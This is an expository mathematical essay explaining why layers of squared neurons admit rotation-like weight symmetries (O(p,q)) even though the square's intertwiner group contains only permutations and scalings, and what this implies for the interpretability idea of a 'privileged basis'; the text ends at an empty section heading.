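# Why a layer of squared neurons can be rotated although the square itself cannot, and what this means for a "privileged basis"

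## Two facts about squared neurons that seem to conflict

A typical layer of an artificial neural network takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, applies a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function) to each sum, and then combines the results. Each weighted sum, together with its activation, is a neuron. The most familiar activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The square is simpler, at least for algebra. It makes every output of the layer a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, and we can work out exactly which sets of weights compute the same function.

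The answer matters for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts that people can understand. Researchers in the field often study neurons one at a time. The usual reason for thinking that single neurons are the right parts is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately. This is also true in a layer of squared neurons, yet some of these layers compute exactly the same function after a rotation that mixes the neurons.

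### The squared layer

Let x be the input, a vector of d numbers, and let the layer have h neurons. Neuron i has a row of input weights w_i, and its weighted sum is z_i = w_i · x. Stacked on top of one another, the rows form an h by d matrix W, so that z = Wx. The layer squares each z_i, and a second matrix A, with m rows and h columns, combines the squares into m outputs:

f(x) = A (Wx)^2

Here the exponent squares each coordinate separately, and there are no bias terms. The matrix A is the readout, which in a deep network would be the next layer's weights. Column i of A is the output vector of neuron i, which determines how much that neuron's square adds to each output.

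Row k of A, written a_k, holds the weights for output k. That output is a weighted sum of the squares (w_i · x)^2, and multiplying them out leaves only terms in x_i^2 and x_i x_j. One symmetric matrix can hold all the coefficients:

output k = x^T B_k x, where B_k = W^T diag(a_k) W

Here diag(a_k) is the matrix with the entries of a_k on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. B_k is the interaction matrix of output k. Its diagonal entries are the coefficients of the squared inputs, and each off-diagonal entry is half the coefficient of a product of two inputs. Every quadratic function has exactly one such symmetric matrix, so B_k determines output k.

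A layer with two inputs and one output could have two squared neurons whose weighted sums are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, both with output weight 1. The output is then (x1 + x2)^2 + (x1 − x2)^2 = 2 x1^2 + 2 x2^2. Its interaction matrix has 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so you cannot tell from the matrix that the neurons squared the sum and the difference of the inputs.

Theorists use such layers because the algebra is tractable. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, study one-output networks whose neurons raise their weighted sums to a power, which is two for the squared layer. Interpretability researchers study a close relative, the bilinear layer g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), which multiplies two weighted sums per neuron and becomes a squared layer when V equals W. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) and *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based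 mechanistic interpretability* (2024) both analyse bilinear layers directly from their weights, the latter through interaction matrices. Some language models use another relative, squared ReLU, which squares positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model of 31.6 billion parameters that uses it, but *Training nGPT* (2026), which adopts the Nemotron-3 architecture for its experiments, reports a loss about 1 per cent lower when SwiGLU, another activation, replaces squared ReLU.

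### Changing the basis of the hidden space

The h weighted sums are the coordinates of a point in an h-dimensional space, the hidden space, where each neuron has its own axis. We can also locate the same point using other axes, just as we can locate a place on a map by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west. Switching from one set of axes to another is called a change of basis, and it means multiplying the coordinate vector z by an invertible matrix M.

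If a hidden layer has no activation function, changing its basis has no effect on what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) begins its list of symmetries with this case, using a two-layer linear network that multiplies by W1 and then by W2. Replacing W1 by M W1 and W2 by W2 M^(-1), for any invertible M, can change all the hidden values but leaves the outputs the same, because M^(-1) and M cancel. An activation function between the two matrices keeps them from cancelling directly, and for most M no other change to W2 restores the outputs.

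A permutation matrix reorders the coordinates, and a diagonal scaling multiplies each coordinate by its own nonzero number. Neither mixes coordinates. A rotation does mix them, while preserving all lengths and angles. Rotating a pair by the angle t sends (z1, z2) to (cos t · z1 − sin t · z2, sin t · z1 + cos t · z2). Because t can be arbitrarily small, rotations form a continuous family, whereas permutations are isolated from one another.

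Rotations and reflections together make up the orthogonal group O(h), the set of all h by h matrices that leave the sum z1^2 + ... + zh^2 unchanged. It is a group because combining two members, or undoing one, always gives another member. Describing a rotation takes one independent angle for each pair of neurons, which means one angle for two neurons and 4,950 for a hundred.

The less familiar group O(p,q) consists of the matrices that preserve a sum of p squares minus a sum of q squares, where p + q = h. O(h) is the case with no minus signs. For example, one matrix in O(1,1) sends (z1, z2) to (5/4 z1 + 3/4 z2, 3/4 z1 + 5/4 z2). It moves the point (3, 1) to (4.5, 3.5), which is further from the origin, but the difference of the squares is still 8. When p and q are both positive, matrices in O(p,q) can stretch vectors by arbitrarily large factors, while those in O(h) always preserve length.

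Every squared layer has some unsurprising symmetries. We can reorder the neurons if their output vectors move with them, or double a neuron's input weights if we divide its output vector by four. Arjevani and colleagues call such reorderings and rescalings "trivial". They don't undermine the idea of a neuron, because the layer still has the same neurons afterwards, numbered or scaled differently.

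### Where "privileged basis" comes from

The phrase "privileged basis" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of the transformer, the architecture of most current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, apart from a normalisation step that the study sets aside. One could therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust those matrices to match without changing the model's output. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the stream has no privileged basis.

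By their definition, a privileged basis exists when some aspect of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, encourages features to line up with the axes. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. They list the activations of the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that contain ordinary neurons, among the places with a privileged basis. This led directly to the practical advice that examining single coordinates makes sense in the MLP layers but not in the residual stream.

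Two papers from the following year explained the reasoning. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that a coordinate-wise activation "breaks the symmetry" of the hidden space, because the network applies the nonlinearity in only one basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, allow the M and M^(-1) trick, so their axes are arbitrary and researchers have to look for meaningful directions by other means. It argued that asking whether a neuron is interpretable only makes sense if the basis is privileged, but did not claim that a privileged basis is enough to make neurons interpretable. Features often fail to line up with the axes, for instance because the network represents more features than it has neurons.

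Much work depends on that condition. A thousand-dimensional space has infinitely many directions but only a thousand axes, so a reason to start with the axes greatly narrows a researcher's search. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) suggested that the symmetries of the ReLU might provide that reason, and they tested the idea on image classifiers. They rotated the hidden representation and counted the units that matched a human concept. The count fell in standard networks but not in networks without an activation function at that point, as one would expect if the activation made the axes special.

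Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) still use this argument in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for small sets of units that account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. The sets were about a hundred times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP output, one matrix multiplication later. To explain the gap, they hypothesized that the neurons form a privileged basis "due to the element-wise nonlinearity" and the outputs do not.

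The term "privileged basis" does not always mean quite the same thing. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses it for directions that a function such as the activation makes different from the others, whether or not features end up along them. Axes can also become special without an architectural cause. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the coordinates of the residual stream are not arbitrary in practice, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm.

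### The puzzle

Whether a change of basis can get past an activation function is a precise question, and Godfrey and colleagues gave it a precise form. For the square, it asks for an invertible matrix M such that some other invertible matrix N satisfies

square(Mz) = N square(z) for every z.

Such an M is called an intertwiner. Mixing the neurons with an intertwiner before the square has the same effect as a fixed linear mixing after it, which the readout can always undo. The first fact is that the square has very few intertwiners. According to Godfrey and colleagues, who derive the intertwiners of common activations, those of the square are the permutations, the diagonal scalings with nonzero entries, and products of the two. No rotation of a pair of neurons is an intertwiner except quarter turns and half turns, which only swap axes or flip signs.

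The second fact needs only two neurons and the output z1^2 + z2^2. Turn the pair by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are (z1 − z2)/√2 and (z1 + z2)/√2, and their squares are

(z1^2 + z2^2)/2 − z1 z2 and (z1^2 + z2^2)/2 + z1 z2.

Both squares have changed, and each now contains the product z1 z2, which neither had before. The products have opposite signs, so they cancel in the sum, and the output is still z1^2 + z2^2. The point (3, 1) makes a convenient check:

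| Change | (3, 1) becomes | The two squares | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 9 and 1 | 10 |
| Swap the coordinates | (1, 3) | 1 and 9 | 10 |
| Double the first coordinate | (6, 1) | 36 and 1 | 37 |
| Turn by 45 degrees | (√2, 2√2) | 2 and 8 | 10 |

The doubling in the third row is an intertwiner. It changes the sum, but the readout can restore it by giving the first square a weight of one quarter. The 45-degree turn in the last row is not an intertwiner, but it leaves the sum unchanged, as would a turn through any other angle.

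Arjevani and colleagues point out that every one-output network with two or more squared neurons has symmetries beyond the trivial ones. These symmetries come from O(p,q), where p and q count the positive and negative output weights. For cubes, fourth powers and so on, by contrast, almost every choice of weights has only the trivial symmetries, as long as the layer is not too wide and apart from a few exceptional sizes.

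Being able to rotate the layer makes it harder to interpret its neurons one by one. In the earlier example, the neurons computed x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. After the 45-degree turn they compute √2 x2 and √2 x1, and the layer's output is still 2 x1^2 + 2 x2^2. An analyst with the first set of weights would report one neuron that responds to the sum of the inputs and another that responds to their difference. An analyst with the second set would report one neuron for each input. Both would be right about their weights, and no experiment on the layer's inputs and outputs could give a reason to prefer one report over the other.

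This seems to conflict with the argument from the activation function. Both layers apply their nonlinearity coordinate by coordinate, each in its own basis, as the argument requires. If that were enough to make a basis special, we would expect the layer's function to determine its neurons up to order and scale, but here a whole circle of different choices of neurons gives the same function.

The two facts are compatible because an intertwiner has to work for every readout that could be attached to the squares, while the 45-degree turn has to work for only one. That readout adds the squares with equal weight, which cancels the product term that the turn creates. If the layer had a second output equal to z1^2 alone, the turn would change that output, for example from 9 to 2 at the point (3, 1).

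## Which linear maps pass through an elementwise square

The claim that the square has so few intertwiners has a short proof. Godfrey and colleagues define intertwiners for any activation σ, with σ in place of the square:

σ(Mz) = N σ(z) for every z.

On h neurons, the matrices M that satisfy this condition form a group, the intertwiner group of σ.

M must be invertible because a change of basis cannot merge two hidden points into one. N does not have to equal M, since doubling a coordinate before squaring it multiplies the square by four. But N must be the same matrix for every z, because the readout has to undo it and the readout is a fixed matrix. If N is invertible, replacing the readout A with A N^(-1) undoes it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers, by similar reasoning, want comparisons of networks to ignore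 every invertible mixing of a layer's activations, because the next linear layer could reverse it. The next layer can reverse any invertible mixing applied after the activation function, but not every one applied before it.

The condition must also hold at points that a particular layer never reaches. Suppose a layer has one input x and two neurons that compute x and 2x. Its hidden points all lie on one line, and both squares are multiples of x^2, so any invertible M would satisfy the condition on that line. The definition does not depend on W. It also leaves out the readout, so in effect it treats the squares themselves as the layer's outputs.

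A stricter condition is N = M, which means that M commutes with the activation. Pacini, Dong and colleagues (2024) study this condition in *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations*, extending a 1996 theorem by Wood and Shawe-Taylor. They need it to design networks whose features transform in the same way before and after the activation. For the square, it would leave only the permutations, because scaling by λ becomes scaling by λ^2, and 1 is the only nonzero number equal to its own square. The looser condition is the right one for symmetries of the weights, since the readout can absorb the difference between λ and λ^2.

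### The proof for the square

If M is an intertwiner, its partner N must be M with every entry squared. Let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Squaring leaves e_j unchanged, so setting z = e_j in the condition gives square(M e_j) = N e_j. The left side is column j of M with every entry squared, and the right side is column j of N. Godfrey and colleagues use the same step for other activations σ and get N = σ(M) σ(I)^(-1), provided that σ(I) is invertible. Here I is the identity matrix and σ acts on each entry.

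It remains to see which M satisfy the condition at all other points. In row i, it says

(M_i1 z_1 + ... + M_ih z_h)^2 = N_i1 z_1^2 + ... + N_ih z_h^2.

Multiplying out the left side gives a term M_ij^2 z_j^2 for each neuron and a term 2 M_ij M_ik z_j z_k for each pair of neurons. The right side has no products of different coordinates. Two polynomials that agree at every z have the same coefficients, so

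N_ij = M_ij^2, and M_ij M_ik = 0 whenever j and k are different.

Each row of M can then have at most one nonzero entry. Because M is invertible, each row has exactly one, and no two rows have theirs in the same column. M is therefore a permutation matrix times a diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries. Conversely, every matrix of this kind passes through the square. For example, if M sends (z1, z2) to (3 z2, −2 z1), then N sends (z1^2, z2^2) to (9 z2^2, 4 z1^2).

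The 45-degree turn fails because no N can produce the product z1 z2 from the squares of z1 and z2. For example, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have squares (1, 1), but the turn moves them to (0, √2) and (√2, 0), whose squares are (0, 2) and (2, 0). N would have to map (1, 1) to two different results, which no function can do, linear or not.

Rotating (z1, z2) by an angle t gives the first square a product term of −sin(2t) z1 z2, which vanishes only when t is a multiple of 90 degrees. With more neurons, the intertwiners that preserve length are the permutations combined with sign flips. There are finitely many of these, 8 for two neurons and 48 for three, so they cannot form a continuous family of rotations. Only the scalings can vary continuously. A layer of a hundred squared neurons has a hundred scaling factors, compared with 4,950 angles of rotation.

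### Other activations

Godfrey and colleagues prove a similar result for almost any activation σ. If σ is continuous, differentiable except at finitely many points, and neither constant nor linear, its intertwiners are permutations times diagonal matrices. "Linear" here has to include functions such as x + 1, whose graph is a straight line that misses the origin. For x + 1, any invertible matrix whose rows each sum to 1 is an intertwiner, such as the one with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which mixes the coordinates.

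Their proof replaces the comparison of coefficients with derivatives. Take row i of the condition and differentiate with respect to z_j:

M_ij σ'(M_i1 z_1 + ... + M_ih z_h) = N_ij σ'(z_j).

If row i has two nonzero entries, M_ij and M_ik, we can hold z_j fixed and vary z_k. The right side depends only on z_j, so it stays constant while the number inside σ' on the left runs through the whole number line. The derivative must therefore have the same value everywhere it exists, and the graph of σ must be a straight line. The theorem excludes that case, so no row can have two nonzero entries. For the square, σ'(x) = 2x, and the argument reduces to the previous one.

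Once mixing is ruled out, we can check each coordinate separately to find which nonzero numbers λ have a matching μ such that σ(λx) = μ σ(x) for every x. ReLU allows every positive λ, with μ = λ, but no negative λ, because a negative λ would send all positive inputs to zero. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, equals one half at x = 0, which forces μ = 1 and then λ = 1. The Gaussian bell curve also forces μ = 1, but it is symmetric about zero and so allows λ = −1. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) applies the theorem to the sine and to tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Both allow sign flips, because changing the sign of the input changes the sign of the output.

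| Activation | Matrices M that pass through | Matching N |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no activation) | All invertible matrices | M |
| Sigmoid, GELU | Permutations | M |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | Permutations times positive scalings | M |
| Tanh, sine | Permutations times sign flips | M |
| Gaussian | Permutations times sign flips | Absolute values of the entries of M |
| Power x^d, with d at least 2 | Permutations times nonzero scalings | d-th powers of the entries of M |

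Leaky ReLU keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs, where ReLU has none. GELU is a smooth curve that closely resembles ReLU away from zero, yet it loses all the scalings. Godfrey and colleagues also measured how much scaling by λ before GELU differs from scaling by λ after it. For inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution, the root-mean-square difference approaches 0.127 λ for large λ, which is about 18 per cent of the root-mean-square output. An intertwiner has to be exact, so the table marks this moderate discrepancy the same as a total failure.

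The square has the same intertwiner group as the cube and the fourth power, whose neurons usually cannot be rotated. The group therefore can't explain why squared neurons can be rotated.

### From intertwiners to weights

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that every intertwiner gives a symmetry of the weights. In a squared layer, replace W by MW and A by A N^(-1). The new layer computes

A N^(-1) square(MWx) = A N^(-1) N square(Wx) = A square(Wx),

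which is what the old layer computed. Take the earlier layer, whose neurons compute x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 with output weights 1 and 1, and apply the matrix that sends (z1, z2) to (3 z2, −2 z1). The neurons now compute 3(x1 − x2) and −2(x1 + x2), the output weights become 1/9 and 1/4, and the output is the same as before.

In a deep network, each hidden layer can have its own intertwiner. The weight matrix W_i that leads into hidden layer i becomes M_i W_i N_(i−1)^(-1), and any bias vector b_i becomes M_i b_i. This multiplies the activations of layer i by N_i, but the next layer's weights include the inverse of N_i, so the network's function stays the same. Layers joined by residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output as in a transformer, must use the same matrix. Godfrey and colleagues found no corresponding identity for points inside a residual block.

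In *Relative Representations*, García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024) argue that these symmetries partly explain why networks trained from different starting points develop similar hidden representations. When they joined the early layers of one network to the late layers of another, they added a normalisation step that removes differences in scale between neurons.

### The coordinate rays

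Godfrey and colleagues prove that the intertwiners of ReLU are exactly the matrices that map the set of coordinate rays to itself, where a coordinate ray is the half-line from the origin in the positive direction of one neuron's axis. A positive scaling maps each ray to itself and a permutation exchanges rays, so every intertwiner preserves the set. Conversely, a matrix that preserves the set must send each e_j to a positive multiple of some e_i. Since the matrix is invertible, it sends different rays to different rays, so it is a permutation times a positive scaling.

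We can also recover the axes from the group. If every intertwiner of ReLU maps a given finite set of rays to itself, then each ray in the set lies along a positive or negative axis. For example, the set cannot contain the ray through (1, 1). The intertwiners that multiply the first coordinate by 2, 3, 4 and so on move this ray to the rays through (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and so on, and a finite set can't contain them all.

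The same reasoning applies to the square if we replace rays with whole lines, because the square also allows negative scalings. By this theorem's criterion, the square singles out its neuron axes as strongly as ReLU does.

This method does not recover the axes for GELU. GELU's only intertwiners are the permutations, which preserve many finite sets of rays unrelated to the axes, such as the single ray through (1, 1, ..., 1). GELU allows fewer changes of basis than ReLU, so it would be odd to conclude that its neurons are less special. The method recovers the axes only when there are enough scalings to move every ray off the axes, so it does not work as a general test of whether an activation makes its neurons special.

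### Symmetries that the activation does not supply

These theorems show that intertwiners produce symmetries of the weights, but not that all symmetries of the weights come from intertwiners. Godfrey and colleagues claim only that "at least some" equivalent networks arise from intertwiners, and Zhao and colleagues also state the result in only this direction.

*Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) states an "if and only if" result only for a fixed rule, which multiplies one weight matrix by an invertible matrix g and the next by the inverse of a second matrix that depends on g alone. Such a rule preserves the network's function for all weights if and only if the activation satisfies the intertwiner condition. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) likewise defines a symmetry group as one that preserves the function at every setting of the weights.

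The 45-degree rotation does not meet this standard. If we rotate the neurons without changing the readout, the output stays the same when the output weights are 1 and 1. But with output weights 1 and 2, the output at the hidden point (3, 1) changes from 11 to 18.

García-Castellanos and colleagues describe network symmetries as all the weight changes that preserve a network's function, and add that these changes are sometimes called intertwiners. For squared layers, equating the two would leave out the rotations.

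Duplicate neurons are a simpler example that works with any activation. If two neurons have the same input weights, only the sum of their output vectors matters, so we can add any vector to one and subtract it from the other without changing the layer's output. Intertwiners that leave W unchanged can generally only swap the two neurons. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) includes groups of neurons with shared input weights in its account of symmetry, alongside permutation and scaling.

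To prove that no symmetries are missing, we have to consider every weight setting that computes a given function. This set is called the function's fibre. Zhao and colleagues call a symmetry group complete if it can take any member of a fibre to any other. They report that the group of permutations and sign flips is complete for tanh networks under known conditions. These permutations and sign flips are exactly the intertwiners of tanh.

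Two ReLU neurons can compute the same function without being related by a positive scaling. For example, a neuron with input weight 0 always outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no positive scaling turns one bias into the other. Still, some ReLU architectures have a set of weight settings of positive measure with no symmetries beyond permutations and positive scalings. Zhao and colleagues mention networks whose layers never increase in width and networks whose layers are all wider than the input.

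The rotations of a squared layer with one output do not require unusual weights, unlike the extra symmetries in the duplicate-neuron and ReLU examples, which depend on special cases such as two identical neurons or an input weight of exactly zero.

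## Why a layer with one output can be rotated

Take a squared layer with one output and output weights a = (a_1, ..., a_h). Suppose we mix its weighted sums with an invertible matrix M and choose new output weights a'. The output stays the same if

a'_1 (Mz)_1^2 + ... + a'_h (Mz)_h^2 = a_1 z_1^2 + ... + a_h z_h^2

at every hidden point z that the layer can reach. The layer can reach every hidden point when W has full row rank, meaning that no row of W is a combination of the others. This requires at least as many inputs as neurons, and almost every W of that shape has it. Both sides of the equation are quadratic functions of z, so they agree everywhere exactly when their symmetric matrices agree:

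M^T diag(a') M = diag(a).

Any M and a' that satisfy this equation give a layer-level symmetry, which is a change of W and A together that leaves the layer's function unchanged. If W does not have full row rank, the equation is still sufficient, but other choices of M may also work.

The intertwiner condition is the same problem for a layer whose outputs are the h squares, so that its readout is the identity matrix I. A replacement readout A' must satisfy A' square(Mz) = square(z) for every z, which is the intertwiner condition with A' = N^(-1). Given A', we can replace any other readout A with A A'. So the intertwiners are exactly the matrices M for which every readout has a replacement, while a single readout can have replacements for many more.

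Godfrey and colleagues ran an experiment that depends on this distinction. They trained a small image classifier with ReLU activations, multiplied the weights leading into one layer by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the random matrix was an intertwiner than when it was orthogonal. They explain that, for a random orthogonal matrix, no matrix B can undo the effect on all inputs by changing the next layer's weights from W_next to W_next B. This holds for their ReLU network, but in a squared layer with one output and equal output weights, the identity is such a B for every orthogonal matrix, because the readout doesn't have to change.

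The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists rotations as symmetries of one kind of nonlinear layer, the radial rescaling layer, which multiplies the whole hidden vector by a number that depends only on the vector's length. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so rotating before the activation gives the same result as rotating after it, whatever the readout is. For powers such as the square, the survey lists only permutations and positive scalings.

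### The table of products

We can see where the extra freedom comes from by writing all the products z_i z_j in an h by h table, the matrix z z^T. At the hidden point (3, 1), the table has the rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). Replacing z by Mz turns the table into M z z^T M^T, and each new entry is a fixed linear combination of the old ones:

(Mz)_i (Mz)_j = the sum over all k and l of M_ik M_jl z_k z_l.

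If a layer passed the whole table to its readout, the readout could therefore undo any invertible M. *Robust Subspace-Constrained Quadratic Models for Low-Dimensional Structure Learning* (2026) uses this argument for a model that describes data with a short hidden vector and all the pairwise products of its coordinates. New coefficients can compensate for every rotation of the hidden vector and give the same output, so the model's function cannot determine the hidden axes.

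The elementwise square passes on only the table's diagonal, which holds h of the h(h+1)/2 distinct entries. But the diagonal after a rotation also depends on the old off-diagonal entries. For (3, 1), the 45-degree turn gives a table with the rows (2, 4) and (4, 8). Its diagonal entries are 2 = (9 + 1)/2 − 3 and 8 = (9 + 1)/2 + 3, where the 3 is the product z1 z2. A readout that receives only the squares 9 and 1 does not receive this product, but the product cancels when the two new squares are added.

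In general, the square of neuron i after the change contains the term 2 M_ik M_il z_k z_l for each pair k, l. An intertwiner must keep this term out of every square separately. With one output, it is enough that the terms cancel in the weighted sum:

a'_1 M_1k M_1l + ... + a'_h M_hk M_hl = 0 for every pair k, l.

This is the off-diagonal part of M^T diag(a') M = diag(a). The diagonal part makes the coefficients of the squares come out right.

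We can also use the equation to test a particular M. Solving it for the new output weights gives diag(a') = (M^(-1))^T diag(a) M^(-1), so the readout can absorb M exactly when the right-hand side is a diagonal matrix. Consider the 45-degree turn with output weights 1 and 2. In the turned coordinates z1' and z2', the old output z1^2 + 2 z2^2 becomes

3/2 z1'^2 − z1' z2' + 3/2 z2'^2.

The readout only combines squares, so no new choice of output weights can produce the term −z1' z2'. The 45-degree turn is therefore not a symmetry for the original output weights, even if we are free to change the readout.

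### Three readouts

When both output weights are 1 and we keep them fixed, the equation reduces to M^T M = I. This is the definition of an orthogonal matrix, so every rotation works. As the rotation angle changes, the hidden point moves around a circle on which z1^2 + z2^2 is constant.

With output weights 1 and 2, the curve of constant output is an ellipse. We can turn the ellipse into a circle by multiplying z2 by √2, then rotate, and then divide the second coordinate by √2 again. The combined change is

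z1' = cos t · z1 − √2 sin t · z2

z2' = (sin t / √2) · z1 + cos t · z2.

The first square now contains −2√2 sin t cos t · z1 z2, and the second contains +√2 sin t cos t · z1 z2. The readout doubles the second square, so the two terms cancel. At t = 90 degrees the change becomes z1' = −√2 z2 and z2' = z1/√2, which is an intertwiner. As t increases from 0 to 90 degrees, the original neurons change continuously into a swapped and rescaled copy of themselves. Every matrix along this path is a layer-level symmetry, but only the two at the ends are intertwiners.

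Output weights of 1 and −1 give the output z1^2 − z2^2, which is constant along a hyperbola. The changes that preserve it are called hyperbolic rotations:

z1' = cosh t · z1 + sinh t · z2

z2' = sinh t · z1 + cosh t · z2.

Here cosh t = (e^t + e^(−t))/2 and sinh t = (e^t − e^(−t))/2, and the output stays the same because cosh^2 t − sinh^2 t = 1. Setting e^t = 2 gives the earlier example of a matrix in O(1,1), with entries 5/4 and 3/4.

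| Output weights | Change | (3, 1) becomes | Weighted squares | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Circular, t = 45 degrees | (1.41, 2.83) | 2 + 8 | 10 |
| 1 and 2 | Elliptical, t = 45 degrees | (1.12, 2.21) | 1.26 + 9.74 | 11 |
| 1 and −1 | Hyperbolic, e^t = 2 | (4.5, 3.5) | 20.25 − 12.25 | 8 |

Unlike circular and elliptical rotations, which return to their starting point after a full turn, hyperbolic rotations never return. If we apply the hyperbolic change in the table ten times, the point (3, 1) moves to about (2048.001, 2047.999). The squares are then about 4,194,308 and 4,194,300, and their difference is still 8. Suppose the two neurons originally computed x1 and x2. After ten steps, both compute almost exactly 512 (x1 + x2), with opposite output weights, and the layer's output depends on the relatively small difference between their squares. Someone who looked at these neurons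 individually would find two near-duplicates, although one original neuron depended only on x1 and the other only on x2.

In exact arithmetic, the weights can grow without limit in this way while the function stays fixed. After three more steps, however, a computer that stores about seven significant digits would round both neurons to 16,384 and output 0 instead of 8. A training penalty on large weights would also be higher for the settings with larger weights.

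### Any number of neurons

In a wider layer, we can mix any two neurons and leave the rest unchanged. The mixing is circular or elliptical if their output weights have the same sign, and hyperbolic if the signs differ. A layer with 50 positive and 50 negative output weights has 2,450 pairs of neurons with the same sign and 2,500 with opposite signs.

Arjevani and colleagues describe all these changes together. They first scale the neurons so that p output weights are 1 and the other q are −1. With these weights fixed, the matrices M that satisfy M^T diag(a) M = diag(a) form the group O(p,q). The group has one independent direction of movement for each pair of neurons, so its dimension is h(h−1)/2 whatever the signs are.

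If all output weights are nonzero and W has full row rank, we can obtain every solution of the equation M^T diag(a') M = diag(a) by scaling the neurons until the output weights are 1 and −1, applying a matrix from O(p,q), and then rescaling or reordering the neurons. The numbers p and q cannot change, because an invertible change of variables never alters how many positive and how many negative squares a quadratic function contains (Sylvester's law of inertia). So no symmetry of the layer can turn output weights of 1 and 1 into 1 and −1.

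The matrix M in the elliptical case depends on the output weights through the factor √2. A fixed 45-degree turn fails the stricter definitions of symmetry, but a rule that adapts to the weights preserves the function whenever the output weights are positive. The rule multiplies each z_i by √a_i, rotates the result, and then divides by the same factors. Zhao and colleagues allow such rules because their definition of a symmetry includes transformations that are not linear in the weights.

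### Counting the free directions

A count of dimensions provides an independent check. A layer with d inputs, h neurons and one output has hd + h weights. If h is at most d, its interaction matrix B has at most h nonzero eigenvalues, each with its own direction, and these directions are perpendicular to one another. The first direction has d − 1 free parameters, the second has d − 2 because it must be perpendicular to the first, and so on. Adding the h eigenvalues gives

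hd − h(h−1)/2

dimensions for the functions that the layer can compute. The rest of the weight dimensions, h(h+1)/2 of them, belong to the fibre. Scaling the neurons accounts for h of these, and the remaining h(h−1)/2 match the dimension of O(p,q) exactly.

Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, calculated such dimensions by computer. They chose random weights and counted the independent ways the function can change when those weights change slightly. A layer with three inputs, two neurons and one output has eight weights. Its set of functions had dimension 5 when the neurons squared their weighted sums, and dimension 6 for every power from the third to the sixth. The fibre therefore has three dimensions for the square, two from scalings and one from a rotation, but only the two scaling dimensions for the higher powers.

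The Alexander–Hirschowitz theorem, from algebraic geometry, gives the dimension of the set of functions that a one-output layer of this kind can compute. With d inputs and h neurons, the dimension is the smaller of hd and the number of coefficients in the polynomial, with two kinds of exception. These are four isolated cases with third or fourth powers, and all squared layers in which h is at least 2 and less than d. When h equals d, the neurons of a squared layer can still be rotated, and the layer is not on the list of exceptions only because it can compute every quadratic function. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, such a layer has 10,100 weights, which can change in 5,050 independent directions, exactly half the total, without changing the function.

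The count is different for layers with more neurons than inputs, because W cannot have full row rank. With 10 inputs and 100 neurons there are 1,100 weights, but a quadratic function of 10 inputs has only 55 coefficients, so a generic fibre has 1,045 dimensions. A rotation of the hidden space has 4,950 angles, which is more than 1,045 because the hidden points fill only a 10-dimensional part of that space. Many different rotations therefore move those points in the same way and give the same weights.

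In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) study when a network's function determines its weights up to trivial symmetries. They call a network globally identifiable if this holds for almost all weights, and finitely identifiable if there are only finitely many alternatives beyond the trivial ones. Finite identifiability requires the dimension of the set of functions the network can represent to equal the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. A squared layer with h hidden neurons and one output falls short of this by h(h−1)/2, so with two or more neurons it is not even finitely identifiable.

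Usevich and colleagues prove that a layer with h neurons, one output and at least h inputs is globally identifiable when the power is at least 2 + 1/(h−1). The square falls just 1/(h−1) short of this bound. Because the bound is only a sufficient condition, we need the rotations to show that the layer is not identifiable when the power is 2.

*Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) nevertheless defines a network's "group of symmetries" using only the trivial ones, permutations and scalings. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, also start from permutations and positive scalings, but they warn that a fibre can contain more than these produce. They therefore restrict part of their theory to "regular" weights, where scalings are the only small changes that leave the function the same to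 first order. They expect this to exclude special cases such as inactive or duplicate neurons.

However, the restriction to regular weights excludes all weights of a one-output squared layer with two or more neurons, because the changes that preserve the function to first order always have more dimensions than the scalings provide. When Dong and Cheng treat squared networks explicitly, they use a matrix Q, which is the interaction matrix B under another name. Using Q does remove the rotations, because Q is the same at every point of a fibre.

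### The shape of a fibre

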